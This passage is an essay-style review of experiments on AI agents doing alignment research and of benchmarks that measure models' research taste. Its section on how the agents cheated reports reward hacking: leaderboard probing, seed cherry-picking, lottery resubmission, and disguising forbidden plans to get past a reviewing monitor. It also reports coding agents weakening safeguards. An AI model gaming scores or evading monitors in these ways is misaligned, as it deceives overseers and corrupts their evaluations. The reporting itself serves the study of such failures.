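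The improvements also came with losses in other abilities, which the scoring mostly ignored. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. The reported method lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but it is hard to explain all ten by chance. Developers may not want an assistant that is more honest but worse at following instructions.

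### Agents and 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had all published on at least one of the ten problems. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehavior, and the agents' best method scored higher than the best human method on all seven. The agents took the lead after an average of 6.4 hours.

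The comparison favors the agents because they could revise their ideas after every result, while the people submitted an idea and never saw how it did. In three of the seven cases, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen those results could have tried something else.

The agents' result was also the best of about 150 methods, some of which scored well by luck. If all 150 methods truly covered 30% of the distance and random variation typically shifted a score by two points, the highest score would be about 35%, even though no method was better than the others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct contest. They propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

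In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on an audit covering all ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples, but it had worked to raise the score on that audit, while full alignment training also has to address problems outside the ten.

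### Starting from a human idea

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could still help by telling the agents where to begin. In 30 runs, they told the agent to implement one of the human ideas faithfully and then improve on it. In another 30 runs on the same problems, the agent chose its own starting point. Both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

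This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, where different starting points helped a great deal.

| Experiment | What the agents received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | A different vague direction each | PGR of 0.97 |
| Wen and colleagues | No direction | PGR a little below 0.69 |
| Wen and colleagues | Specific ideas written by Claude in advance | Much slower progress |
| Chen and colleagues | One specific human idea per run | No better than choosing their own |
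| Chen and colleagues | Five different human ideas for five agents | No better than choosing their own |

One difference is that vague directions lead the agents to explore different approaches without committing them to a particular method. The human ideas in the second experiment were specific, like the ones that had done badly in the first, but they did less harm, perhaps because the agents could abandon them after a fair trial. The starting point may no longer matter once an agent is free to leave it and has dozens of results to learn from.

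The agents in the second experiment also converged, but on methods that worked. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own answers with the sycophancy removed, an approach that builds on a well-known 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one of two answers. The agents had first read a survey of the literature, and good methods for these problems had already been published. On jailbreaks and hidden uncertainty, the agents switched together to a different kind of training when it began to score higher. Convergence does little harm when the shared method is a good one, but in the first experiment the shared method was worse than several alternatives.

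Across the ten problems, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely the agents explored and how well they scored. They also tried forcing the agents to explore by accepting only methods that a judge model considered novel. The novel methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks. In the audits, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual one and the novel method for sycophancy did worse, so the benchmark scores were not enough to tell which novel method was worth keeping.

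The second experiment also used a newer model. Because the model, the problems, the literature survey and the kind of guidance all changed at once, nobody can tell which made the difference. The first experiment was also only one comparison between two groups of nine agents on a single problem.

In both experiments, people had already chosen the problem and how to score it, so the comparisons test only tactical taste. If weak-to-strong supervision were the wrong problem to study, the agents with directions and those without would both have been working on the wrong problem. In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues picked the model with the most room for improvement for each kind of misbehavior. That is a sensible way to design a test, but it rules out problems that have no solution or are not worth solving.

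Their result therefore gives no reason to think that agents can do this research without people choosing the problems. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. Agents would have no score to improve when working on these failures.

### How the agents cheated

In both experiments, some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On the first experiment's mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also identified which language model had written each program and which of those models made more mistakes.

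These shortcuts find correct answers but don't show how a weak supervisor can train a strong student. Harder test questions did not expose them, because the most common answer to a harder mathematics problem was still usually right. Anthropic examined what the agents had done, found the shortcuts, and disqualified them.

Other agents exploited the scoring system to find correct answers. An agent would submit its predictions, change one and submit again. If the score rose, the new answer was correct. Agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of. Others trained the model many times with different random seeds, kept the version that scored highest by chance and used it to train the next one.

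The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents saved their submissions for cheating.

The second experiment was harder to cheat in. The agents had to submit a trained model instead of predictions, they never saw the test questions, and a monitor read their code before each run. Even so, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.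 Some attempts involved more than one of these. Resubmission was the only kind of cheating that ever reached the top three of a leaderboard.

The 2.4% rate is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor is reliable, and the monitor was based on the same model as the agents and could share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The problem also occurs outside experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

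### Can volume replace taste?

Anthropic concludes from the first experiment that a large volume of ideas might make up for poor research taste. The main bottleneck in alignment research would then be evaluation, or designing experiments whose results people can trust. Wen and colleagues go a little further, writing that if taste means only picking directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether researchers need taste or just diversity.

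A calculation with invented numbers supports both parts of Anthropic's conclusion. Suppose 20% of a good researcher's ideas work, but only 2% of an agent's. Suppose also that every idea that works passes the test, as do some that don't.

| | Good researcher | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that work | 20% | 2% |
| Ideas needed for a better-than-even chance of one that works | 4 | 35 |
| Passing ideas that really work, if 5% of bad ideas pass | 83% | 29% |
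| Passing ideas that really work, if 0.4% of bad ideas pass | 98% | 84% |

At half an hour per experiment, an agent can test 35 ideas in less than a day, so it easily makes up for its poor choices by trying more ideas. But most of the ideas that pass the first test are bad. For the agent's successes to be as trustworthy as the researcher's, the test has to let through about a twelfth as many bad ideas. In the ten-direction example, this means raising q from 0.95 to 0.996.

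Taste therefore partly substitutes for evaluation. People can reasonably believe a good researcher's result after a fairly weak test because the idea was promising to begin with. A developer that replaces this judgment with a large volume of experiments needs much better tests, and the agents' cheating suggests that such tests are hard to build. Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their tasks resistant to shortcuts, but the agents still found several that the team had not foreseen.

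The experiments support the first half of the conclusion for tactical taste. Agents beat the researchers' methods, and they succeeded with approaches the researchers would have dismissed. But the agents had to try varied ideas for the volume of work to help. Nine agents without directions did a great deal of work but got stuck on similar ideas until people gave them a few vague suggestions. In that case, a little human direction probably helped more than a lot of extra labor would have.

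The second half of the conclusion matters more for strategic taste, because designing an evaluation includes deciding what to measure. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model answers for every benchmark they considered. By choosing benchmarks, they decided what would count as deception or sycophancy, and therefore what the agents would work on. A mistake in that choice would have sent all 1,601 attempts in the wrong direction, even though the agents' scores would still have risen.

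Anthropic suggests that this bottleneck could be eased if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked on many kinds of task. Developers could then use those methods to train AI to judge fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. The coding result and the production trial cast doubt on this, since the agents' methods tended to depend on the particular models and data they came from.

Nathan Lambert, who trains and writes about language models, draws nearly the opposite lesson from faster research labor. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. As that work gets easier, he argues, good ideas become more valuable than good execution. His argument concerns research on more capable models, where a team can try an idea and see whether it helps.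 By the calculation above, he is right whenever experiments are slow. If an agent needs 35 attempts and runs them one after another, it finishes within a day when each takes half an hour, but needs almost three years when each takes a month.

Chen and colleagues expect alignment experiments to become more expensive. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and researchers may need many long runs to see them. An agent could then test only a handful of ideas instead of the hundreds it tests now, so choosing which ideas to test would matter again. As one remedy, they suggest training a model to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs the experiment.

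### Agents at work in OpenAI

Both experiments used problems that people had prepared for agents. OpenAI has published figures on its staff's use of agents in their daily research, most of which is about building more capable models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labor.

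Very little of this activity involved choosing research directions. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Coding was the largest category in January and grew further, while technical help and monitoring of training runs also increased. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. They also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

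A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November. EconoTimes gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task without help.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. If they learned to choose tasks that agents are good at, the success rate would rise even if the agents didn't improve. Better delegation would still make the research faster.

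It is less clear how much research the extra labor produced. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that researchers' use of coding agents had risen about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. A shortage of computing power, which OpenAI said in September might become a more important limit, could explain this. Researchers could also have been choosing better experiments, but the count would be the same if the agents were busier without improving the research.

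There is some evidence of faster progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal information, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of the increase. The estimate covers capabilities on tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show whether alignment research sped up at all.

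EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, counted in weeks of work, rose 77% from January to September, partly because of new hires and staff who moved from other work after a security incident in July. OpenAI has no comparable figure for what this labor achieved.

On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can find a sign error by reading the proof, but an alignment team could build a year of work on a flawed benchmark before anyone thought to question it.

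OpenAI's researchers were divided about the agents' judgment. In interviews that The Rundown AI summarizes, they criticized it and complained of "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than agents at coming up with ideas.

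## Tests of whether AI models can judge research directions

OpenAI's researchers formed their opinions of the agents' judgment by working with them. Other groups have tried to measure models' research taste directly by giving them choices and checking their answers. Developers could use such measurements to decide how much to delegate. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR assessment of agents inside four leading developers, which found no evidence that any developer relied on agents to set research agendas.

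A test of research taste is hard to grade because, unlike a mathematics test, it has no answer key. The tester first has to choose a standard for right answers, such as experts' preferences or citations.

### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They started from 93 proposals that staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a fellowship program. Each described about four months of work for one or two people, on topics such as keeping an untrusted model under control.

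Claude Opus 4.6 then worked backward from each proposal to questions that might have prompted it. One question was what research would help when defenses against hidden instructions do well on benchmarks but new kinds of attack still get through after deployment. Baig and colleagues threw out questions that were vague or gave away the original idea, added some of their own, and kept 45. The model wrote about 80 proposals for each question. Several rounds of selection, mostly by graders based on the same model, left three per question, or 135 in all.

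This selection may have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 had already rated every surviving proposal highly, so the selection probably removed many of the quality differences that a similar model could detect.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. An overall score of 1 meant the proposal resembled the output of a typical language model, and 5 meant it resembled the work of a full-time safety researcher. The four researchers on each question then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher revised their own scores.

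To check the scores, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Across all levels of confidence, they agreed 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% after, when guessing would give 50%. Where the first researcher was strongly confident, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before and 65 after, that rise could be chance. Much of the improvement from 53% overall to 68% among confident judgments therefore came from setting aside the judgments that researchers were unsure of.

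Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also allowed pairs that answered different questions, which gave them many more to choose from. One proposal then appeared in 40 of 166 pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

They estimate that other researchers agree with the final labels 77% of the time. When the proposals in a pair answered different questions, often no outside researcher had read both, so they took one researcher's score for each proposal and compared the scores. On the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

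In recordings of the researchers' discussions, about a third of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, found it confusing or did not know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalize, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of making progress. Researchers can clear up a misreading by talking, but they have to test a technique to find out whether it generalizes.

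The 77% figure applies to clear cases. On the unfiltered proposals, one researcher's first judgment predicted a colleague's only slightly better than chance. Carlsmith had asked whose standard an "expert-level" automated researcher would have to meet, and the experts did not share a standard for most of these proposals.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues gave the 92 pairs to 19 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other 18 scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on other work.

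Even 60% is weak evidence of skill. It is about 55 correct answers out of 92, and a model that guessed would do that well about 4% of the time. If 19 models guessed independently, at least one would reach 55 about half the time.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Longer reasoning raised its accuracy from 48% to 60% when it saw both proposals, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. No other model improved in both formats.

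Fable 5 also scored 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies, given its overall score, that it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. Baig and colleagues attribute much of this weakness to models favoring proposals that answer the question closely, although the instructions told both models and researchers not to focus on that. When they removed the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

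The 69% figure is the more relevant of the two to strategic taste, because proposals for different questions differ in the problem they address as well as in approach, while proposals for the same question differ mainly in approach. But the 74 pairs reuse many of the same proposals, so they provide less information than 74 pairs with no proposals in common would.

Other errors had little to do with research. Reversing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' past preferences, the models often just identified which techniques a particular researcher liked. The examples helped only some models.

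Newer models do not seem to have improved. Sarah Wang reran the test on three of them in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). The AI Futures Model assumes that taste improves as models become more capable, and this result does not support that assumption for safety research. However, a test with 92 pairs could easily miss an improvement of several points.

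### Ten minutes for a four-month project

The researchers also had little time. For every five questions, they spent 90 minutes reading and scoring alone and 60 minutes in discussion, which comes to ten minutes per proposal, with three proposals per question. Someone deciding whether to spend four months on a project would normally look up earlier work and perhaps try a small experiment. Both the labels and the models' answers are therefore first impressions, and more careful judges might rank the same proposals differently.

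The models also lacked the researchers' discussion stage, in which a colleague could point out a misread proposal. Longer reasoning might help a model catch such mistakes itself, but it reliably helped only Fable 5. The results therefore show that models did worse than researchers who had talked to a colleague. Nobody measured how researchers would do on the 92 pairs alone and at first reading. Letting several models discuss each pair would be an easy way to make the comparison fairer.

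Nobody has carried out the 135 proposals, so each label records only which proposal a researcher expected to be better. More pairs, more time and a discussion among models would improve the test, but they would not change this.

### Moments when the researcher went wrong

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test of smaller decisions from the company's own research. Staff reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. They found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track.

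Models saw a researcher's session only up to a certain point and suggested a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these figures do not mean that the model has better judgment than the researchers. When staff repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's step was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

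How often a model would improve on a researcher's decisions depends on how many of those decisions were detours. If 30% were detours and the rest were strong, a model with these success rates would have the better suggestion about a third of the time. It would have the better suggestion more than half the time only if over two thirds of the decisions were detours. A model could still be a useful second opinion if the researcher could tell which of its suggestions to take.

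The judge also knew how the researcher's step had turned out but not how the model's would have, since nobody tried it. A researcher's step that wasted an afternoon may therefore have looked worse to the judge than a model's suggestion that would have wasted a week.

Anthropic regards the rise from 51% to 64% as an early sign that models are getting better at the judgment calls AI research depends on, and says research taste may be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. The test supports this for tactical taste, since the researcher had already chosen the problem and the judge assessed only which step would have served the session better. If the builders of the flawed lie detector had used the model, it might have earned a win by suggesting the change that raised their score from 388 to 395.

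### Results, later papers and reviewers

Three other studies used different standards, all for research on AI in general instead of safety.

Kanke had agents rank their own research ideas and then had every idea tested. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments, once working alone and once as a team of copies of itself. It estimated the probability that each experiment would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to pursue. Other agents then ran the experiments, and three auditor models ranked the experiments after seeing the results.

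The agents were better at coming up with ideas than at choosing among them. The auditors and two models that checked for earlier work judged 194 of 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. An agent's top choice was the auditors' favorite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment the agent had written down first was the favorite about as often as its top choice.

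Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first. Kanke had models list the follow-ups they would expect from each paper, and 61% of the agents' first experiments were on these lists, compared with 35% of their fifth. Agents also preferred experiments likely to come out as predicted. The first choice passed its threshold in 47% of cases and the last choice in 29%. An agent with these preferences and a small budget would mostly run safe experiments, much like the cautious biomedical scientists Rzhetsky and colleagues studied.

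The 38% may also be too high, because the auditors were models too and, like the agents, ranked obvious follow-ups higher. Kanke used no human judges, so nobody knows whether people would have chosen the same favorites or ranked the experiments better.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged AI agents' research proposals against the papers that people published next. They gave the agents the literature on four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, and the agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals. They then measured how closely the proposals resembled papers published between January and August 2026, and how closely those papers resembled one another. The proposals' similarity to the papers was about 26% of the papers' similarity to one another in the literature cited, and 18% in the ideas.

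The agents overlapped with people more often on the problem than on the approach. Writing more proposals did not help much. When Zhong and colleagues made some groups of proposals up to 17 times larger, the match leveled off far below the human level. If the field's choices were good, this is evidence against the hope that a large enough set of ideas will include what a researcher with good taste would have tried.

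To test whether those choices were good, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 192 documents, half proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which were which. The papers averaged 49 out of 100 overall and the proposals 39. The gap was larger for expected success (71 against 50), and larger still for proposals that resembled no human paper. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these proposals were weaker directions rather than opportunities people had overlooked.

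The comparison favors the papers in one respect, because they came only from projects that had already produced publishable results. The reviewers also often recognized the agents' work, labeling 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers.

The same ratings show that a model can match many of its field's ideas and still make weak proposals. Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but its proposals got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, but its proposals averaged 47, close to the rating for the human papers.

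The third standard is reviewers' scores. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the results from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, which left 1,099 research plans. They counted a plan as sound if reviewers had given the paper a high score for soundness and as unsound if the score was low, and they left out papers in between. Twelve models then had to say which plans were sound, meaning that the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis.

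On average, the models approved 92% of the sound plans but also 74% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject anything not clearly strong, the models approved only 20% of the unsound plans, but also only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model with the standard instructions, rejected every plan.

The conference's reviewers had seen the results, which might have affected their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models approved 65% of the plans that these researchers labeled unsound, and about the same share of the plans among the 327 that were unsound by the conference's labels.

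An agent that used such judgments to filter its own ideas would gain little. Suppose it has 100 plans, 20 of them sound. With the standard instructions, it would approve about 18 sound plans and 59 unsound ones, so 24% of the approved plans would be sound. With the strict instructions, it would approve about 7 sound plans and 16 unsound ones, which would raise the share to 31% but reject nearly two thirds of the sound plans.

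| Test | What counts as the right answer | Who is compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanke, rTaste | Auditor models' ranking after the experiments ran | Six models and random choice, with no people | First choice matches in 38% of cases, against 20% at random |
| Zhong and colleagues, IdeaTaste | Papers that people published in 2026 | Six models and the authors of those papers | 26% of the human level on literature, 18% on ideas |
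| Ho and colleagues, SoundnessBench | Conference reviewers' soundness scores, checked by 12 researchers | Twelve models and the reviewers | Models approve 74% of unsound plans |

### Agreeing with the field and being right

*TastyBench* (2025), an earlier test by Parv Mahajan and colleagues, treated research taste as the ability to rank finished papers by how many citations they gathered and how fast. This standard is easy to apply without a panel of experts, but it rewards a model for predicting which papers will get attention. In 2024, papers on better sparse autoencoders would probably have scored well, while a paper comparing them with a linear probe might not have.

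Experts' preferences have a similar weakness. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% implies that p is about 0.87 or about 0.13, because researchers who usually picked the worse proposal would agree with each other as often as researchers who usually picked the better one. Experienced researchers are very unlikely to be wrong 87% of the time, but the agreement rate alone doesn't rule that out. If they share a mistaken belief about which problems matter, they will agree on every pair of proposals that the belief affects.

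A model with better judgment than its field would lose points on a test that measures agreement with experts. If experts were unanimous on 100 pairs of proposals and wrong about 30 of them, a model that always picked the better proposal would score 70%, while one that copied the experts would score 100%. Training models to predict expert judgment would therefore train them to copy experts, including their mistakes.

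Experts can also change their opinion of an idea once somebody tries it. Kanke describes two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which experts who didn't know who had written each idea rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's. When researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared.

These standards are still useful for narrower purposes. A model that matched experienced researchers on TASTE could give feedback on a draft proposal as a colleague would, which is the use Baig and colleagues intend. A model that could recognize unsound plans would save a team from running some experiments that cannot test their hypotheses. But a sound plan can still address a problem that does not matter. Reviewers' soundness scores are not meant to measure importance, and expert judgments, citations and later papers all reflect what the field currently believes is worth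 doing. If the field is working in the wrong direction, a model that matches its judgments will favor that direction too.

Testing a judgment about research directions requires seeing what happens afterward. Jaffe and Sherburn did this in TasteVal by scoring the results of experiments that models and human experts chose. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much experiment time as the best expert on each problem to do equally well, although the estimate is very uncertain (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37). Other recent models could barely predict researchers' preferences on TASTE. Models may judge research directions better when results can correct them, but the two tests differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

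TasteVal also shows the limits of testing by outcomes. Jaffe and Sherburn designed its problems to give quick feedback and a clear score. It tests only tactical taste, as does Chen and colleagues' comparison of agents with 28 researchers.

Cheap research labor could make it possible to carry out proposals like those in TASTE and check whether the ones experts preferred or the ones models preferred worked better. The human proposals behind the test had a computing budget of up to $15,000 a month for four months. On that budget, carrying out all 50 proposals in the final pairs would cost at most $3 million in computing, and agents could do much of the work.

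Carrying out the proposals would show which ones don't work. It would take longer to find out whether a successful proposal was relevant to safety, as it did with sparse autoencoders, because someone would have to try its result on a problem it was supposed to help with.

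## Ways to give AI researchers better judgment

Several groups have tried to train AI models to judge research better. What a model can learn depends on the feedback it gets. Psychologists studied the same problem earlier in human experts, because experience makes people very good at some judgments but only makes them confident about others.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on these conditions although they had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails and Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuition works.

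Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some can recognize a life-threatening infection before blood tests detect it, though at first they cannot explain how. Infections have early signs, and the nurses see many infants and soon learn which ones were ill. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Highly educated specialists do no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, apparently because large historical events are too complex to predict.

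An expert's confidence is weak evidence of which case applies. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain when making them.

### Where alignment researchers get good feedback

Some alignment work meets both conditions. A researcher who chooses settings for a probe sees the result within hours and may make hundreds of such choices in a year. Agents can make far more. Chen and colleagues' agents made 1,601 attempts, which were enough to learn a lot about which training methods raise which scores. The attempts provided almost no information about how to choose a problem, because people had already chosen it.

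Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for expertise to be uneven. Auditors, for example, can be good at assessing hard data such as unpaid bills but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A model might likewise have excellent tactical taste but poor strategic taste.

Practice with misleading feedback can also make judgment worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected them. Each time a hunch was confirmed, he trusted his intuition more. The builders of the flawed lie detector were in a similar position, because the test that reassured them had the same flaw as their training data.

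### Learning from citations

Citations are the most plentiful signal. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues collected 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing, and was rewarded if it picked the paper with more citations.

Tong and colleagues tested each pair of papers in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose correctly both times. Training raised the accuracy of a mid-sized open model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from after the training period. It also scored 88.5% at picking which of two conference submissions had better review scores, although it had trained only on citations.

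Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge trained on citations to train another model to propose research. For each published paper, the model wrote several follow-up ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. A panel of three language models compared the ideas, which nobody carried out, and preferred the trained model's to the original model's 81.5% of the time. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a judge that had never trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on citation data.

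### Learning from journals

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used journals' decisions instead of citations, which take years to accumulate and partly reflect where a paper appeared. They reduced published papers to short pitches containing the research question and theory but no methods or results. Models had to read each pitch and predict the standing of the journal that published the paper, on a scale of four tiers. For management research, the models trained on 4,479 examples.

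| Who judged the 120 management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading AI models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of those editors, without ties | 41.6% |
| Small model that learned from written reasoning and rewards | 40.3% |
| Best small model trained directly on the tiers | 59.2% |

Six of the eleven leading models put no pitches in the lowest tier. The trained models' confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy. Across eight social sciences, they were correct on 94.6% of pitches in the top tenth by confidence.

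A model trained on thousands of journal decisions can outperform the editors who made them, partly because it can average out their inconsistency. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar, older result. In 1970, Goldberg fitted a simple formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians, and the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated because it removed the clinician's inconsistency from case to case. However, a model trained on editors' decisions keeps any mistake that most editors share. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

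The comparison also favors the models because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the tier of the journal that published the paper. An editor who thought a top journal had published a weak idea would get the question wrong by saying so.

Standards also change. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent pitches, while the same model trained on newer decisions scored 58.3%. The model trained on older decisions put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier. This is a mild version of the problem Sourbut described, that taste goes out of date as a field changes.

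### Learning from later papers

Another approach is to judge a proposal by how well it anticipates what researchers will do next. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started from machine-learning papers published in 2024. For each paper, a language model used the earlier work cited in it to reconstruct a proposal that could have led to the paper. They trained other models to write such proposals. A separate model then rated how well each new proposal matched the ten most similar papers from 2025, and the proposal's score was its highest rating.

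Training raised the largest model's average score from 63.0 to 69.7. Graduate students with reviewing experience compared its proposals with ones derived from published papers. They preferred the model's proposal 25 times and the paper's 25 times, with 10 ties. A coding agent carried out two of the model's proposals, and both improved on existing methods. However, a proposal can earn a full score by matching a single later paper, even if that paper turns out to be worthless.

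Leading models still need help to reach the ideas in most new papers. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, measured how much, using a version of Twenty Questions. A model asks multiple-choice questions about an unseen paper and states how likely it thinks each answer is. A guide that knows the paper picks the right answer. If the model gave that answer a probability p, the answer costs

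−log₂ p

bits, so an answer it thought 50% likely costs one bit and one it thought 25% likely costs two. On 87 popular deep-learning papers, Claude Fable 5.1 needed a median of about 70 bits to reach the central idea, and a mixture of three models needed about 56.

A model that needs K bits of guidance on average has at least a 2^(−K) chance of reaching the idea without any. Needing ten fewer bits raises that minimum about a thousandfold. The true chance may be much higher than the minimum, but the calculation suggests why a few vague suggestions helped the nine agents in the weak-to-strong experiment so much. However, the guide in this game always knew the right answer. A research leader who picks the wrong direction can supply just as many bits, and the agents will then search efficiently in the wrong place.

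### Learning one researcher's taste

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained each model to follow one person's opinions, whereas citations, journals and later papers combine the opinions of many people. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas on a five-point scale. For each researcher, one model learned to predict the ratings and then rewarded a second, smaller model for ideas the researcher would probably rate highly.

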